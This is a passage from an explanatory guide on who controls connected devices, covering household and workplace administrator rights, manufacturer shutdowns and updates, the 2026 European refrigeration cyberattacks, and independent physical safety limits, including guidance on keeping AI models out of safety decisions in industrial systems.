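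A switch inside the car would avoid both the paperwork and the two-day wait. A 2024 California law required a switch that turns off location tracking and that nobody can override from outside the car. Older cars that could get the switch through a software update had to have it by July 2026, and new cars from 2028. Carmakers argued that they start developing a model nearly ten years before it goes on sale. CalMatters (2026) reported that, one day before the first deadline, Governor Newsom signed a bill changing the dates.

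Under the new dates in California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 28246*, every connected car with location access must have the switch starting with the 2031 model year. Cars of model year 2027 or older must get it by July 2027, and those from 2028 to 2030 must get it as soon as practicable after sale. Both requirements apply "unless technologically infeasible". The section does not say who decides what is infeasible, and CalMatters doubted whether anyone could say when, or if, cars would have the switch. According to the committee's analysis, the bill also limited the rules to vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 6,000 pounds. The aim was to exempt commercial vehicles, but many family pickups and large SUVs also exceed that limit.

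### Parents and children

Parents have good reasons to restrict a child's television or lock the settings of a heater. But restrictions that suit a six-year-old will still apply at sixteen unless somebody changes them, so it helps to review them every birthday. At any age, a child needs to be able to turn on a light, call for help and get out in a fire. A toddler who can open the front door is also in danger, and a high mechanical latch that adults can reach prevents this better than an app.

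A teenager who installs the system may be the only person able to change it, and may then leave for university without sharing the password. At least one parent should have an administrator login and know how to use it.

After a separation, a tablet or speaker that travels with the child can let one parent listen, watch or track location in the other parent's home. Each home should have its own account, and the child's device should join it only as a guest. Separate accounts won't share screen-time rules, so the parents have to agree on these themselves. A child in danger also needs an adult to use the laws above. The U.S. Congress definition of "survivor" covers only people aged 18 or over, but an adult survivor can also remove the phone line of a child in their care from the plan.

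### Landlords and tenants

A landlord who fits a smart lock and thermostat becomes the administrator of devices in the tenant's home. This is useful to the landlord because a new code costs less than a new lock, and remote heating can stop the pipes freezing in an empty flat. The same account may also let the landlord see when the tenant comes and goes, cap the temperature or cancel the entry code. Many countries require a court order for an eviction, but a landlord who cancels the code can lock the tenant out before a court hears the case. SB 50 doesn't help in an ordinary dispute over rent, because a request under it has to involve a crime such as domestic violence or human trafficking.

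The tenant should be the administrator of everything inside the flat during the tenancy. The landlord can keep a mechanical key and a written right to enter, with notice except in an emergency. If the tenant moves out without handing over the accounts, the landlord will need to have the devices reset or replaced, and a deposit can cover that cost.

Shared doors and central boilers need a different solution because no single tenant can run them. The building manager has to stay in charge, so tenants need a mechanical key or someone on call who can let them in. The agreement should set a minimum temperature that the manager can't lower remotely, and should say who can read the door records and for how long.

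### Employers and staff

Employers manage work phones and laptops with software that can require a passcode, remove apps, or lock and erase the device. Many also want it on employees' personal phones before those phones can open work email. Current iPhones and Android phones can keep work data in a separate area, so the employer can erase only that part. Full enrolment can give the employer control of the whole phone, as employees of the medical technology company Stryker learned when their personal phones were among the devices erased. Staff should ask for the separate area or a second phone, and keep a backup in an account of their own. With a separate area, however, the employer can check less of a phone that may already have malware on it.

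For a courier or driver who gets jobs through an app, losing the account means losing the work. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, put the number of such platform workers in the European Union at about 43 million. The EU's Platform Work Directive, in the text from the Council of the EU (2024), contains several limits on how a platform can suspend them:

- A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.
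- The worker must get written reasons, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect.
- The platform must provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision.
- If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't.

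The weak point is how long a review can take. A worker who asks for one on the fifth day may get a reply on the nineteenth, five days after the deadline for correcting the decision. The article on reviews also does not require the platform to keep the account open in the meantime. Two weeks without income may do more harm than a wrong decision corrected overnight. The rule requiring a human decision has the same weakness as two-person approval if one employee must confirm hundreds of suspensions.

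Workers' protection also depends on the country they work in, because EU directives generally bind private companies only through national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass that law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report, listed only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met the deadline, though several other countries had parts of the rules in place. According to Human Rights Watch, Germany and seven other countries had not published even a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but that will not get any worker's account reopened this winter.

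The directive also requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce or substantially change automated monitoring or decision-making. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate. If there are no representatives, the platform must inform the workers directly.

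Some national laws go beyond consultation and give staff representatives in ordinary workplaces a veto. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Whatever their legal powers, representatives should ask who can lock an employee out, how quickly, and who can restore access at night or at a weekend. Employers may object to waiting for a meeting when an account is under attack, so the agreement can let them suspend it at once and explain afterwards, with the employee's pay continuing until someone has reviewed the case.

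### Writing down who controls what

A page of notes is enough for a home, but an office needs a policy that somebody checks. The best time to write either one is while everyone is on good terms.

Naming a second administrator protects everyone if the first dies, quits or loses a password. But if either can remove the other, whoever acts first can take sole control. The rule suggested for the invented office, that neither can remove the other alone, prevents this, but it also stops the remaining administrator from removing a thief who takes over the other account. Having three administrators, any two of whom can remove the third, avoids both problems, and an office can use its outside IT company as the third. Few households will find an app with this rule, but partners can leave a recovery code with a relative they both trust. This helps only if the code still works after someone changes the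 password.

Guests should be able to operate the devices they need but not change other people's access. If guest access has an end date, the owner doesn't have to remember to remove it. *KRATOS* (2019), an earlier paper on the Kratos+ project, noted that August and Kwikset locks offered expiring access, but each maker's feature covered only its own devices. End dates can also go wrong, for example when a carer's code expires during a bank holiday. Anyone who lives in the building should have more than guest rights, including control of heat and light and a way in and out that does not depend on the administrator's goodwill.

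Logs that everyone can see make secret interference harder. If the heating drops every night at two, the household can find out which account lowered it. But a log can also endanger someone who is being abused, because it may show when they went out, who visited or that they have been looking at the settings. Because of this danger, US rules require phone companies to leave calls to certain hotlines out of the records that customers see, according to TLP's *FCC Publishes Safe Connections Report and Order in Fed. Reg* (2023). A reasonable compromise is to show everyone the changes to settings and access rights, and to turn off or quickly delete the record of comings and goings. Someone who is afraid of the administrator should not ask for a shared log.

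The notes should also say how access ends. It is fair to give people a week's notice before they lose heat, light or entry to their own home, so they can object or make other arrangements. Administrator rights over other people should end immediately, because a dismissed IT manager could use a week's warning to erase the company's laptops, and a violent partner could use it to change every password. The former administrator can still collect personal files later under supervision.

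When someone leaves, the remaining people should work through the devices in a fixed order:

1. Save any logs and settings that a court, insurer or new administrator may need, because a reset can erase them.
2. Create a new account with an email address and recovery phone that the departed person can't open.
3. Reset each device to factory settings and add it to the new account.
4. Change the Wi-Fi password, the door codes and the passwords of any linked services.
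5. Where it is safe, try the old login from another phone, both on the home Wi-Fi and away from it.

Resetting the devices can take a weekend, so it is better not to start when the heating is needed. Some products stay tied to the old account even after a reset, to deter thieves, and the new occupant has to ask the former owner or the manufacturer to release them. Someone who has just left an abusive partner may not be able to ask that person, so replacing the lock or thermostat with a cheap manual one may be the quickest way to regain control.

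## Limiting what the manufacturer can do after the sale

The manufacturer can usually change or stop a connected device for as long as the device goes online. The people in a building may agree to share administrator rights fairly, but their agreement doesn't bind the manufacturer.

### How a manufacturer keeps control

Signed updates give a manufacturer the most power. The company keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into every device. To release new firmware, engineers compute a short fingerprint of the file and sign it with the private key. The device computes the fingerprint again, checks it against the signature using the public key, and installs the file only if they match. Many devices repeat the check whenever they start, and some won't install any version older than the one they have. These checks stop criminals from installing malicious firmware, but blocking older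 versions also stops the owner from going back to one. Anyone who can use the private key can perform all four acts, because new firmware can do whatever the hardware allows.

Login servers control people's access without changing the device. After a user signs in, the app receives a digital token that may last only an hour, and the user is locked out if the server doesn't issue a new one. Devices also have their own credentials, some of which expire. In March 2025, many second-generation Chromecasts, which play video from a phone on a television, stopped working because a certificate that Google had issued about ten years earlier expired, though nobody had decided to switch them off.

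Some products also have a licence check, in which the app or device contacts a server to confirm that the customer has paid, and blocks certain functions if they haven't. Remote commands are quicker than updates. The device opens a connection to the cloud and keeps it open, so commands can reach the device even though the router blocks most traffic from outside.

A manufacturer can stop a device from working by closing the service it depends on, without sending a command. As with the iLife vacuum, the owner may not be able to tell the closure from a deliberate shutdown of the device.

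An owner can stop the manufacturer's updates and commands by blocking the device's internet access at the router. This also cuts the device off from the login server and the licence check, so it helps only with devices that work offline.

### When the servers close or change hands

The shutdown of the Revolv hub made this problem widely known. The hub cost about $300, controlled lights and locks, and came with a promise of lifetime service. Nest, then owned by Google, bought Revolv in 2014. It shut down Revolv's servers in May 2016, and the hubs stopped working. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, investigated whether this had unfairly harmed customers. It closed the case that July, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was offering full refunds.

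Ten years later, Belkin shut down the cloud service for Wemo, its line of smart plugs, switches and appliances. Belkin's *Wemo Support Ending* (2026) lists 27 affected products, including heaters, a slow cooker and a baby monitor. The app, remote access and voice control ended on 31 January 2026. Eight of the products could still be controlled locally through HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system, but only if the owner had connected them before that date. An owner who resets one of these plugs, or has to set it up again for another reason, can no longer do so through HomeKit or the Wemo app. Owners who hear that a service is closing should therefore set up local control right away, while the servers that help with setup are still running.

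Belkin offered refunds for products still under warranty. Going by its table of last sales and warranty lengths, only two of the 27 models could qualify, and both worked with HomeKit. Shops may have sold old stock later, but most people whose devices lost everything probably got no refund.

In The Irish Times' *Smart home becomes a harder sell* (2026), a columnist who had owned Wemo products from early on described the loss. The columnist's household had also lost the app for its car charger in November 2025, though the charger still charges the car. The charger did not meet British rules for smart chargers, and the manufacturer decided that supporting the app was no longer worth the money, even for customers in Ireland, where the rules don't apply.

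Google's oldest Nest thermostats also failed in a tolerable way. When Google dropped support for the first two generations in October 2025, owners lost remote control but could still set the heating by hand. Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* mentions reports that these thermostats kept sending data to Google's servers, even though their owners no longer benefited from the connection.

Futurehome, a Norwegian maker of smart-home hubs, kept its service running under a new owner. Its *Terms of Use* record that FHSD Connect acquired the platform from the bankruptcy estate in May 2025. Customers had paid once for the hub, with the app and cloud included, but from 26 June they needed a subscription. According to Futurehome's *FAQ Subscription*, customers who don't subscribe can no longer control their devices through the app after a four-week trial, though they can still operate them by hand.

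Techdirt's *Smart Home Device Maker Renders Devices Dumb* reported that the fee was 1,188 kroner (about $117) a year and that the company counted 38,000 households as customers. If all of them paid, the fee would bring in about 45 million kroner a year. *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control*, from Fight to Repair, a newsletter that campaigns for owners' right to repair, added that a firmware update disabled functions on the home's own network for people who did not pay. If that is right, even a customer who had bought the hub for its local control could lose that control.

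The new owners had a real problem. A company that is paid once for a hub still has to pay for its servers every month. Unless new sales keep covering the cost of serving existing customers, eventually someone has to pay more or those customers lose the service.

### The stolen tractors and the DJI vacuums

In spring 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took farm machinery from a John Deere dealership and moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves couldn't use it because somebody had locked it remotely, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, reported that 27 machines worth almost $5 million were taken and that the dealer, Agrotek, had locked them. DW noted that CNN's account came from a single unnamed source.

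If the account is accurate, the lock made the theft much less profitable, though CNN's source thought the thieves could still sell the machines for parts. The account also suggests that a dealer, not only the manufacturer, can hold the off-switch. A dealer who can lock a stolen combine harvester could presumably lock one whose owner is behind on payments or has argued about a repair bill. A farmer who loses the use of the machine for two weeks at harvest may lose the crop.

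An outsider gained access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums without any decision by the company. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a new Romo with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum talked to DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved ownership of that one machine. The servers accepted the token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. In effect, they checked that the token was genuine but not which vacuum it belonged to. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, Azdoufal's access included live camera pictures, microphone audio and maps of homes.

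Azdoufal did not exploit the access and told journalists about it. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company's staff had already found the flaw in late January 2026, and that it also affected some of DJI's power stations, which are large portable batteries. According to a DJI statement in DroneDJ (2026), two outside researchers later reported the same flaw through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security faults. The owners had done nothing wrong, and a better password would not have protected them. When a manufacturer can reach every device, a mistake in its access checks can give a stranger the same reach.

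DJI then used its central control to correct the problem. It rolled out a fix automatically from 8 February, according to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team.

### The case for central control

If DJI had needed 7,000 owners to install the Romo fix themselves, many would never have done it, because few people read security bulletins about their vacuum cleaner. An automatic update can reach most devices within days, and speed matters because a flaw becomes more dangerous once criminals learn about it from the news.

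Neglected devices also harm people who don't own them. *SB 898* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on connected products, cites Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices that attackers used in 2016 to flood large websites with traffic until they failed. According to the New York State Senate's *Senator Fahy Announces New Bill to Shine Light on Hidden Threat*, over two million devices are still active after their manufacturers stopped supporting them. An owner who skips a patch may never notice any harm, since the device can attack a stranger's website and still work normally at home.

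Safety recalls are another reason to let a manufacturer keep some remote control. In 2016, the batteries in some of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire. Samsung recalled about 1.9 million of the phones in the United States, and owners returned over 93% of them. Samsung prepared an update to stop the remaining 130,000 or so from charging. Letters and refunds had not reached or persuaded their owners, and a burning phone on an aircraft endangers everyone on board. Ordinary recalls of heaters or ovens also leave some products in use, and a manufacturer without remote control can only keep writing to the owners.

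Even so, the mobile operator Verizon at first refused to send out Samsung's update, because some customers had no other phone and might need to call for help over the Christmas holidays. Verizon sent it out in January. A remote shutdown that prevents one danger can create another, and the manufacturer can't always tell which is worse for a particular owner.

Theft protection works best when thieves know about it in advance. After Apple introduced a lock in 2013 that makes a stolen iPhone useless without the owner's password, New York's attorney general reported that iPhone thefts had fallen 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco. Other things changed in those cities too, so the lock may account for only part of the decline. The iPhone lock has an advantage over the tractor lock because the owner turns it on.

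### The critics, and where the two sides really differ

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described the problem in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), before most homes had any smart devices. Zittrain used the term "tethered appliance" for a product that its maker can keep changing after the sale. Zittrain accepted much of the security argument and expected viruses and unreliable software to drive people from open computers to tethered products, but worried about what they would give up, including the freedom to run software the maker had not approved and protection from the state and the courts, which could now reach into homes through the manufacturer. In 2006, for example, a court in a patent case ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing video recorders its customers already had at home, although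 the customers were not parties to the case. An appeals court put the order on hold.

*The Tethered Economy* (2019), by Chris Hoofnagle, Aniket Kesari and Aaron Perzanowski, examines how tethered products affect markets. A buyer can compare two ordinary kettles by price and quality. With a tethered product, the buyer also has to guess what the service will cost in five years, whether the product will work with other brands and how hard it will be to leave. The seller knows more about all of this and can change some of it later. The paper also warns that sellers could enforce their terms automatically, without going to court. The Futurehome fee fits this account closely. Customers could refuse to pay, but replacing a hub means buying a new one and setting up every light and sensor again.

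Rebecca Crootof's *The Internet of Torts* (2019) is about the injuries that follow when a company disables a product remotely. Some car lenders, for example, fit devices that stop the engine from starting when a borrower falls behind. The New York Times reported in 2014 that a mother in Las Vegas, three days late with a payment, couldn't start her car to take her sick daughter to hospital. Crootof argued that US law often protects the company in such cases, because the contract usually warns of remote shutdown and limits the company's liability, and because the rules on defective goods are hard to apply to a product that is partly a service. She proposed making companies liable for harm they could have foreseen. They could still switch devices off, but would have a financial reason to check first who might get hurt.

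Zittrain and the others do not object to fixing a flaw like the Romo's, and the security argument does not justify a new fee on an old hub. The two sides disagree over whether customers can get security fixes without also giving the company the power to impose such a fee. On most devices, the same private key can sign a security patch and an update that removes a function, so an owner who wants the patches has to trust the company with every other update too. Defenders of central control can reply that a company that abuses this trust will lose customers. That is a weak safeguard when the company is bankrupt, has left the market or has customers who can't afford to replace a whole house of its devices.

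The other disagreement is about owners who refuse a manufacturer's changes. Refusing a security patch may harm strangers, which is a fair reason to install patches by default and make refusal a deliberate choice. That reason doesn't extend to subscriptions or redesigns, because refusing them harms nobody else. A reasonable settlement would be for manufacturers to install security patches by default, offer everything else as separate updates that the owner can decline, and shut a device down remotely only if there is a serious danger or the owner asks.

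### What a buyer can choose

The most useful choice is a device that can be controlled locally. A thermostat with a dial and an internal schedule, or a plug that accepts commands over the home network, keeps most of its functions if the manufacturer closes. Buyers should check for local control before comparing brands, since even a large company may drop a product. An independent review is better evidence than the phrase "works offline" on a box, and buyers can repeat the disconnection tests during the return period.

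Matter, an open standard, lets a device take commands directly from a controller in the home, such as a compatible smart speaker, and one device can work with controllers from several companies. A household in a dispute with one company can then use another's app. Tom's Guide's *What happens to your smart home devices when the company vanishes?* (2026) warns that some products still need the manufacturer's app or account for the first setup, and that updates, remote access and special features may depend on the internet. The manufacturer also keeps the signing key, so a bad or hostile update can still change the device.

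A local hub that runs Home Assistant comes third. It can keep some products working after the manufacturer shuts down its service. Many Wemo plugs, for instance, accept commands over the local network, so Home Assistant can still operate them without Belkin's app. However, the hub gives its administrator more power. If only one person in the house understands it, control has passed from the manufacturer to that person.

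Cloud devices with a written guarantee are the last choice, but may suit someone who has no time for upkeep. The guarantee should give a calendar date and cover the app and cloud as well as security patches. It should also rule out new fees for existing functions and promise some form of local control when support ends. A promise of "lifetime support" is not enough. FTC staff found one product with this promise whose support was due to end in 2028, and another whose security updates had stopped in 2021. Even a clear promise may not be kept. When the robot vacuum maker Neato closed in 2023, its parent company Vorwerk promised to keep the cloud running for at least five years, but began closing it in October 2025.

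The costs below are rough estimates for one home.

| Choice | Money | Skill | Risk of missing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device with local control | Often nothing extra | An hour of testing | Low while it can go online, high if the owner blocks it |
| Matter device | A few dollars more each, plus a controller if the home has none | Ordinary app setup | Low until the manufacturer stops issuing updates |
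| Home Assistant hub | About $100 to $200, plus a radio for some devices | A weekend at first, then regular upkeep | High if nobody updates the hub |
| Cloud device with a guarantee | Sometimes a subscription, and a replacement after the end date | Very little | Lowest until the end date |

Many households will want some devices under local control, at least the heating and locks. A workplace can write a guarantee of local control into the purchase contract, with a refund or replacement if the supplier breaks it. A large customer can also ask the supplier to deposit the software and keys with a neutral third party, which releases them if the supplier goes bankrupt.

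Every connected device eventually loses support. *The Last Hurrah*, from Consumer Reports, lists the owner's options: remove the device, keep it but disconnect it from the Wi-Fi, install replacement software if volunteers have written some, or leave it online as it is. The last option is the most dangerous and also the most common, because people often don't notice that support has ended. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to issue a final security update, explain exactly which functions will stop, and add a way for other software to control the device locally. Bose added local control when it ended support for its SoundTouch speakers in 2026, so some functions still work through the app.

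### The law in late 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, has the strictest rules on patches, but most of them apply only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. Security updates must install automatically by default where that suits the product, with an easy way to opt out. Where technically feasible, they must also be separate from updates that change functions, which is close to the settlement suggested above. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have already had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

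The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives users, including businesses, a right to the data that their connected products generate, and lets them pass the data to another company. Products that came onto the market after 12 September 2026 must also make the data easily accessible by design. This helps an owner switch services without losing years of records. However, the right to a thermostat's data does not include a right to control the thermostat.

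Britain's product security rules have been in force since 29 April 2024. They ban default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess, and require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period they will provide security updates. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The rules set no minimum for the update period, so a manufacturer can comply by publishing a very short one.

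The United States has no general federal rule on support periods. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) examined 184 products in 64 categories, from light bulbs to hearing aids. On 163 of the product pages, or 88.6%, staff found no support period or end date. They spent up to three minutes on each page and did not open linked manuals or warranties, because they wanted to search as a shopper would. Using separate three-minute Google searches, they found information on 43 of those 163 products, but found none for the other 120.

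The sample came mostly from lists of recommended and tested products and left out cars, laptops and tablets, so it doesn't represent everything on sale. Cheap unbranded devices may well do worse. The survey also measured only what companies disclosed, so a product with no published support date may still get years of updates. FTC staff wrote that companies that don't disclose how long they will support a product could, depending on the facts, be breaking existing laws on warranties and deceptive or unfair practices, but the staff paper doesn't create a new legal duty.

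In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 72% of Americans who had bought smart devices thought manufacturers should have to disclose how long they will support them. Consumer Reports (2026) cites this result in a letter supporting a New York bill. The bill, New York State Assembly's *Connected consumer product end of life disclosure act* (2026), would require manufacturers to guarantee a support end date that they can't bring forward, and to notify owners six months before support ends. It would also ban sales in the last year before the guaranteed date. The bill had reached the Senate Rules Committee by June (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A10132B*, 2026). The Consumer Technology Association, the manufacturers' trade group, supports more transparency in general but opposes the bill (*Memorandum in Opposition*, 2026).

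California's SB 898 shows how such a bill can be weakened. It first required at least five years of support. Business groups objected that parts run out and that one rule can't fit every product, so the bill's author agreed to require support for a period that meets consumers' "reasonable expectations" instead. Further amendments would have let a manufacturer shorten the period in unforeseeable circumstances, including bankruptcy. These exceptions are reasonable for the company, but customers most need the promise of support when the company goes bankrupt. A committee held the bill on 13 August, which in practice ended its chances for the session (CalMatters, *SB 898*, 2026). The Massachusetts Legislature's *House Docket, No. 5563* (2026) is a similar proposal that would require six months' notice and ban shortening the support period after a sale.

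Belkin had announced the Wemo closure more than six months ahead, so a duty to give notice would have changed little for its customers. The guaranteed date would have helped more, by telling them when they bought a plug how long it would last. None of the laws and bills above expressly forbids a manufacturer to:

- sell a device that can't work without the company's servers
- close those servers once any promised support period has ended
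- start charging for a function that used to be free
- build in a remote command that disables every device it has sold

Ordinary EU sales law covers part of this gap. Since 2022, a shop that sells a smart device to a consumer has had to ensure that the device gets the updates a buyer can reasonably expect. If the sale includes a continuing digital service, the seller is responsible for that service for at least two years. The buyer's claim is against the seller, which helps when the manufacturer is bankrupt or on another continent, but two years is short compared with how long a thermostat lasts.

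From 27 February 2027, New York will ban carmakers and dealers from charging a subscription for a feature that uses hardware already in the car and costs them nothing to keep running, according to Jalopnik's *New York Just Banned Subscriptions For Features Your Car Already Has*. The same rule for homes would protect the buyer of a heated floor, but probably not Futurehome's customers, whose app depended on servers the company had to pay for.

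Britain has gone further for home car chargers. Its smart charge point regulations, in force since June 2022, require that a charger can still charge a car after the charger loses its network connection.

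## Keeping physical stops and safety limits that remote commands cannot override

A charger that works offline can survive a lost connection, but someone with remote access can still misuse a device while it is online. In autumn 2026, attackers made refrigerators in shops across Europe heat the food inside, using a function that the equipment needs for ordinary operation.

### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

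Frost builds up on a commercial freezer's cold coils and blocks airflow, so the freezer's controller, a small computer that regulates the temperature, periodically warms the coils to melt it. On the night of 11 to 12 October, attackers forced freezers in French shops to run this defrost function and set target temperatures of up to 50°C, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026). Clubic's *« Ça ne demande pas de technicité supplémentaire »* reported that the heating lasted six hours in affected stores of the Intermarché group.

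The attackers targeted about 700 sites, mostly supermarkets but also butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. At least 15 fires broke out, according to the French government report described in The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026) put the food losses in the tens of millions of euros.

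A second wave followed on 2 November. The National Wales listed Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden as affected. Romania's cybersecurity agency also reported abnormal temperatures in six stores of one chain, according to Prompt Media's *Atacuri cibernetice asupra instalațiilor frigorifice din Europa* (2026). It is unclear whether the attack reached the UK. Information Age named the country among the victims, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it knew of no impact there, according to 1news.az's *Cyber-attack on supermarket freezers raises alarm over connected devices* (2026).

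That same night, attackers went through a refrigeration supplier to change the settings of cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service. They ordered rooms that should stay at −30°C to heat to 110°C. That was only the target, according to Clubic's *Des hackers de la honte ont réglé des chambres*, although Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reported it as the temperature reached. The alarms worked, and a technician on call saw the temperatures rising. Staff regained control of some units, shut down others and moved their contents. The service lost no blood products. Its deputy director credited monitoring systems independent of the supplier, according to Boursorama's *Des chambres froides de l'Établissement français du sang victimes d'une cyberattaque*.

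On 9 November, France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. French officials cited the servers and other infrastructure behind the attack, similarities to the unit's earlier intrusions, and traces of Farsi. The Farsi is probably the weakest of the three, because an attacker can plant traces of a language. Reuters could not establish exactly how the officials reached their conclusion. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless and one-sided", according to Khaleej Times' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026). Nobody had publicly attributed the November wave by 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026).

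### Many sites and no clear owner

Supermarkets connect their refrigeration controllers to the internet so that contractors can check temperatures and adjust settings remotely. After the October attack, a researcher counted 2,752 systems from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss that were reachable online, 1,590 of them in France. Because so many shops used the same few makes, the attackers could repeat one method at hundreds of sites. Laurence reports in *Cyberattaque des frigos* that the head of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that basic precautions had been missing.

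Nobody had clear responsibility for those precautions. Danfoss told AFP that most of the affected units were old products that no longer received updates, and that it had long advised customers to replace such systems (Tahiti Infos, *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques*, 2026). A shop manager may not know that a working freezer contains an outdated computer, and the contractor may be responsible only for keeping the freezer cold. An update can also mean paying for a visit and stopping the cooling while the contractor works. Tom Hegel, a security researcher quoted by 1news.az, said retailers need to know who is responsible for the equipment's security as well as who repairs it.

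ANSSI has no legal power to order supermarkets to secure their refrigeration. A lawyer told Clubic that NIS 2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers food wholesalers and industrial producers but not businesses that only sell to the public.

Owners or their contractors seem to have reacted, as Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of exposed controllers of the affected makes had fallen by 53% by 5 November. Taking a controller off the open internet is the best first step, and a shop can do it without buying new refrigerators. But it doesn't protect against a contractor's stolen password or a bad update, and new flaws keep appearing. According to Information Age, the security firm Claroty found weaknesses in Danfoss and Copeland controllers before the attacks and said it could exploit them in under 30 minutes with a common AI tool. A shop therefore also needs something that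 limits the damage an intruder can do once inside the system.

### Limits outside the software

The simplest protection against overheating is an independent temperature cut-out, a switch that opens when it gets too hot. An engineer wires it in series with the defrost heater, so current must pass through both the controller's switch and the cut-out. A cut-out set at 25°C would usually allow ordinary defrosting, but it would disconnect the heater long before the cabinet reached 50°C, whatever commands an attacker sent. Units that defrost with hot refrigerant gas need a cut-out that closes the gas valve instead. The fires suggest that some of the French units had no such limit, or had one that failed.

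The cut-out should stay open until somebody resets it by hand. If it reset itself, the heater would switch on and off all night at around 25°C, which might prevent a fire but would still spoil the food.

Even a perfect cut-out can only stop a heating attack and leave the cooling off, much like a power cut. That gives people time to respond if somebody knows the temperature is rising. A full household freezer with its door shut keeps food frozen for about 48 hours without power, according to US food-safety advice, though an open supermarket cabinet warms much faster.

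Intruders can change alarm settings as well as temperatures, according to Prompt Media's report on the Romanian warning. The alarm therefore needs its own sensor, battery and siren, and its own way of calling someone at night. Staff may also become unable to see the current temperature, according to a fact sheet from US agencies covered in Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026). A cheap thermometer with a separate alarm would help with both problems.

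Finally, staff need a way to run the cooling without the controller. In Sweden, a store manager found the freezers set to 50°C and could not reset them, according to Abasto's *FBI Warns of Supermarket Freezer Hacks, Urges 8 Fixes*. With a manual mode, the manager could turn a switch on the electrical panel to disconnect the controller and run the cooling from a plain thermostat. This is especially useful in a large attack, because contractors can't visit hundreds of shops in one morning.

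Homes can use the same methods. Modern British immersion heaters, which heat water in a tank, have a thermostat and a separate cut-out that has to be reset by hand. If a smart timer and the thermostat both fail, the cut-out still stops the water from boiling. To protect against cold, an electrician can wire a plain frost thermostat in parallel with the smart one, so that either can start the boiler. The pipes then won't freeze if someone turns the heating off remotely, as long as the boiler has power and fuel.

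### Why a limit in the same software is no limit

Many controllers let an administrator set a permitted range, such as −25°C to −15°C for a freezer. This prevents typing errors and restricts users with fewer rights. But the range is stored in the controller's memory, so an intruder with administrator rights can change it and then the temperature, and new firmware can ignore it. An alarm threshold, a "manual" button on a touchscreen and a rule requiring a second person's approval have the same weakness if they run on the same controller.

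A limit is independent if someone who fully controls the software would still have to visit the building to exceed it. The US fact sheet, quoted in Food Processing's *Feds Warn U.S. Grocers About Refrigeration Cyberattacks in Europe*, recommends setting limits on the devices "downstream of controllers", meaning those closer to the equipment. This is good advice as long as the controller cannot rewrite those limits.

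AI models need limits of this kind too. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in computers that control physical equipment. The guidance has four principles: understand AI and its risks, check whether it suits the task, set up rules and testing for it, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail.

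The guidance advises strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions in these systems. These models can give wrong answers that sound confident, and their behaviour is hard to test in every situation. The guidance also warns that operators may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. It favours designs that send data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent inbound access.

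In a cold store, for example, a model could read temperatures and suggest when to defrost. If the owner lets it change the settings directly, the cut-out and the independent alarm should work exactly as before. The owner should also be able to disconnect the model without stopping the cooling, and staff should practise doing so.

### Emergency stops

A cut-out works when nobody is there, as in the shops at night. An emergency stop lets someone who sees a danger that no sensor has detected, such as a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine, stop the machine.

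IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

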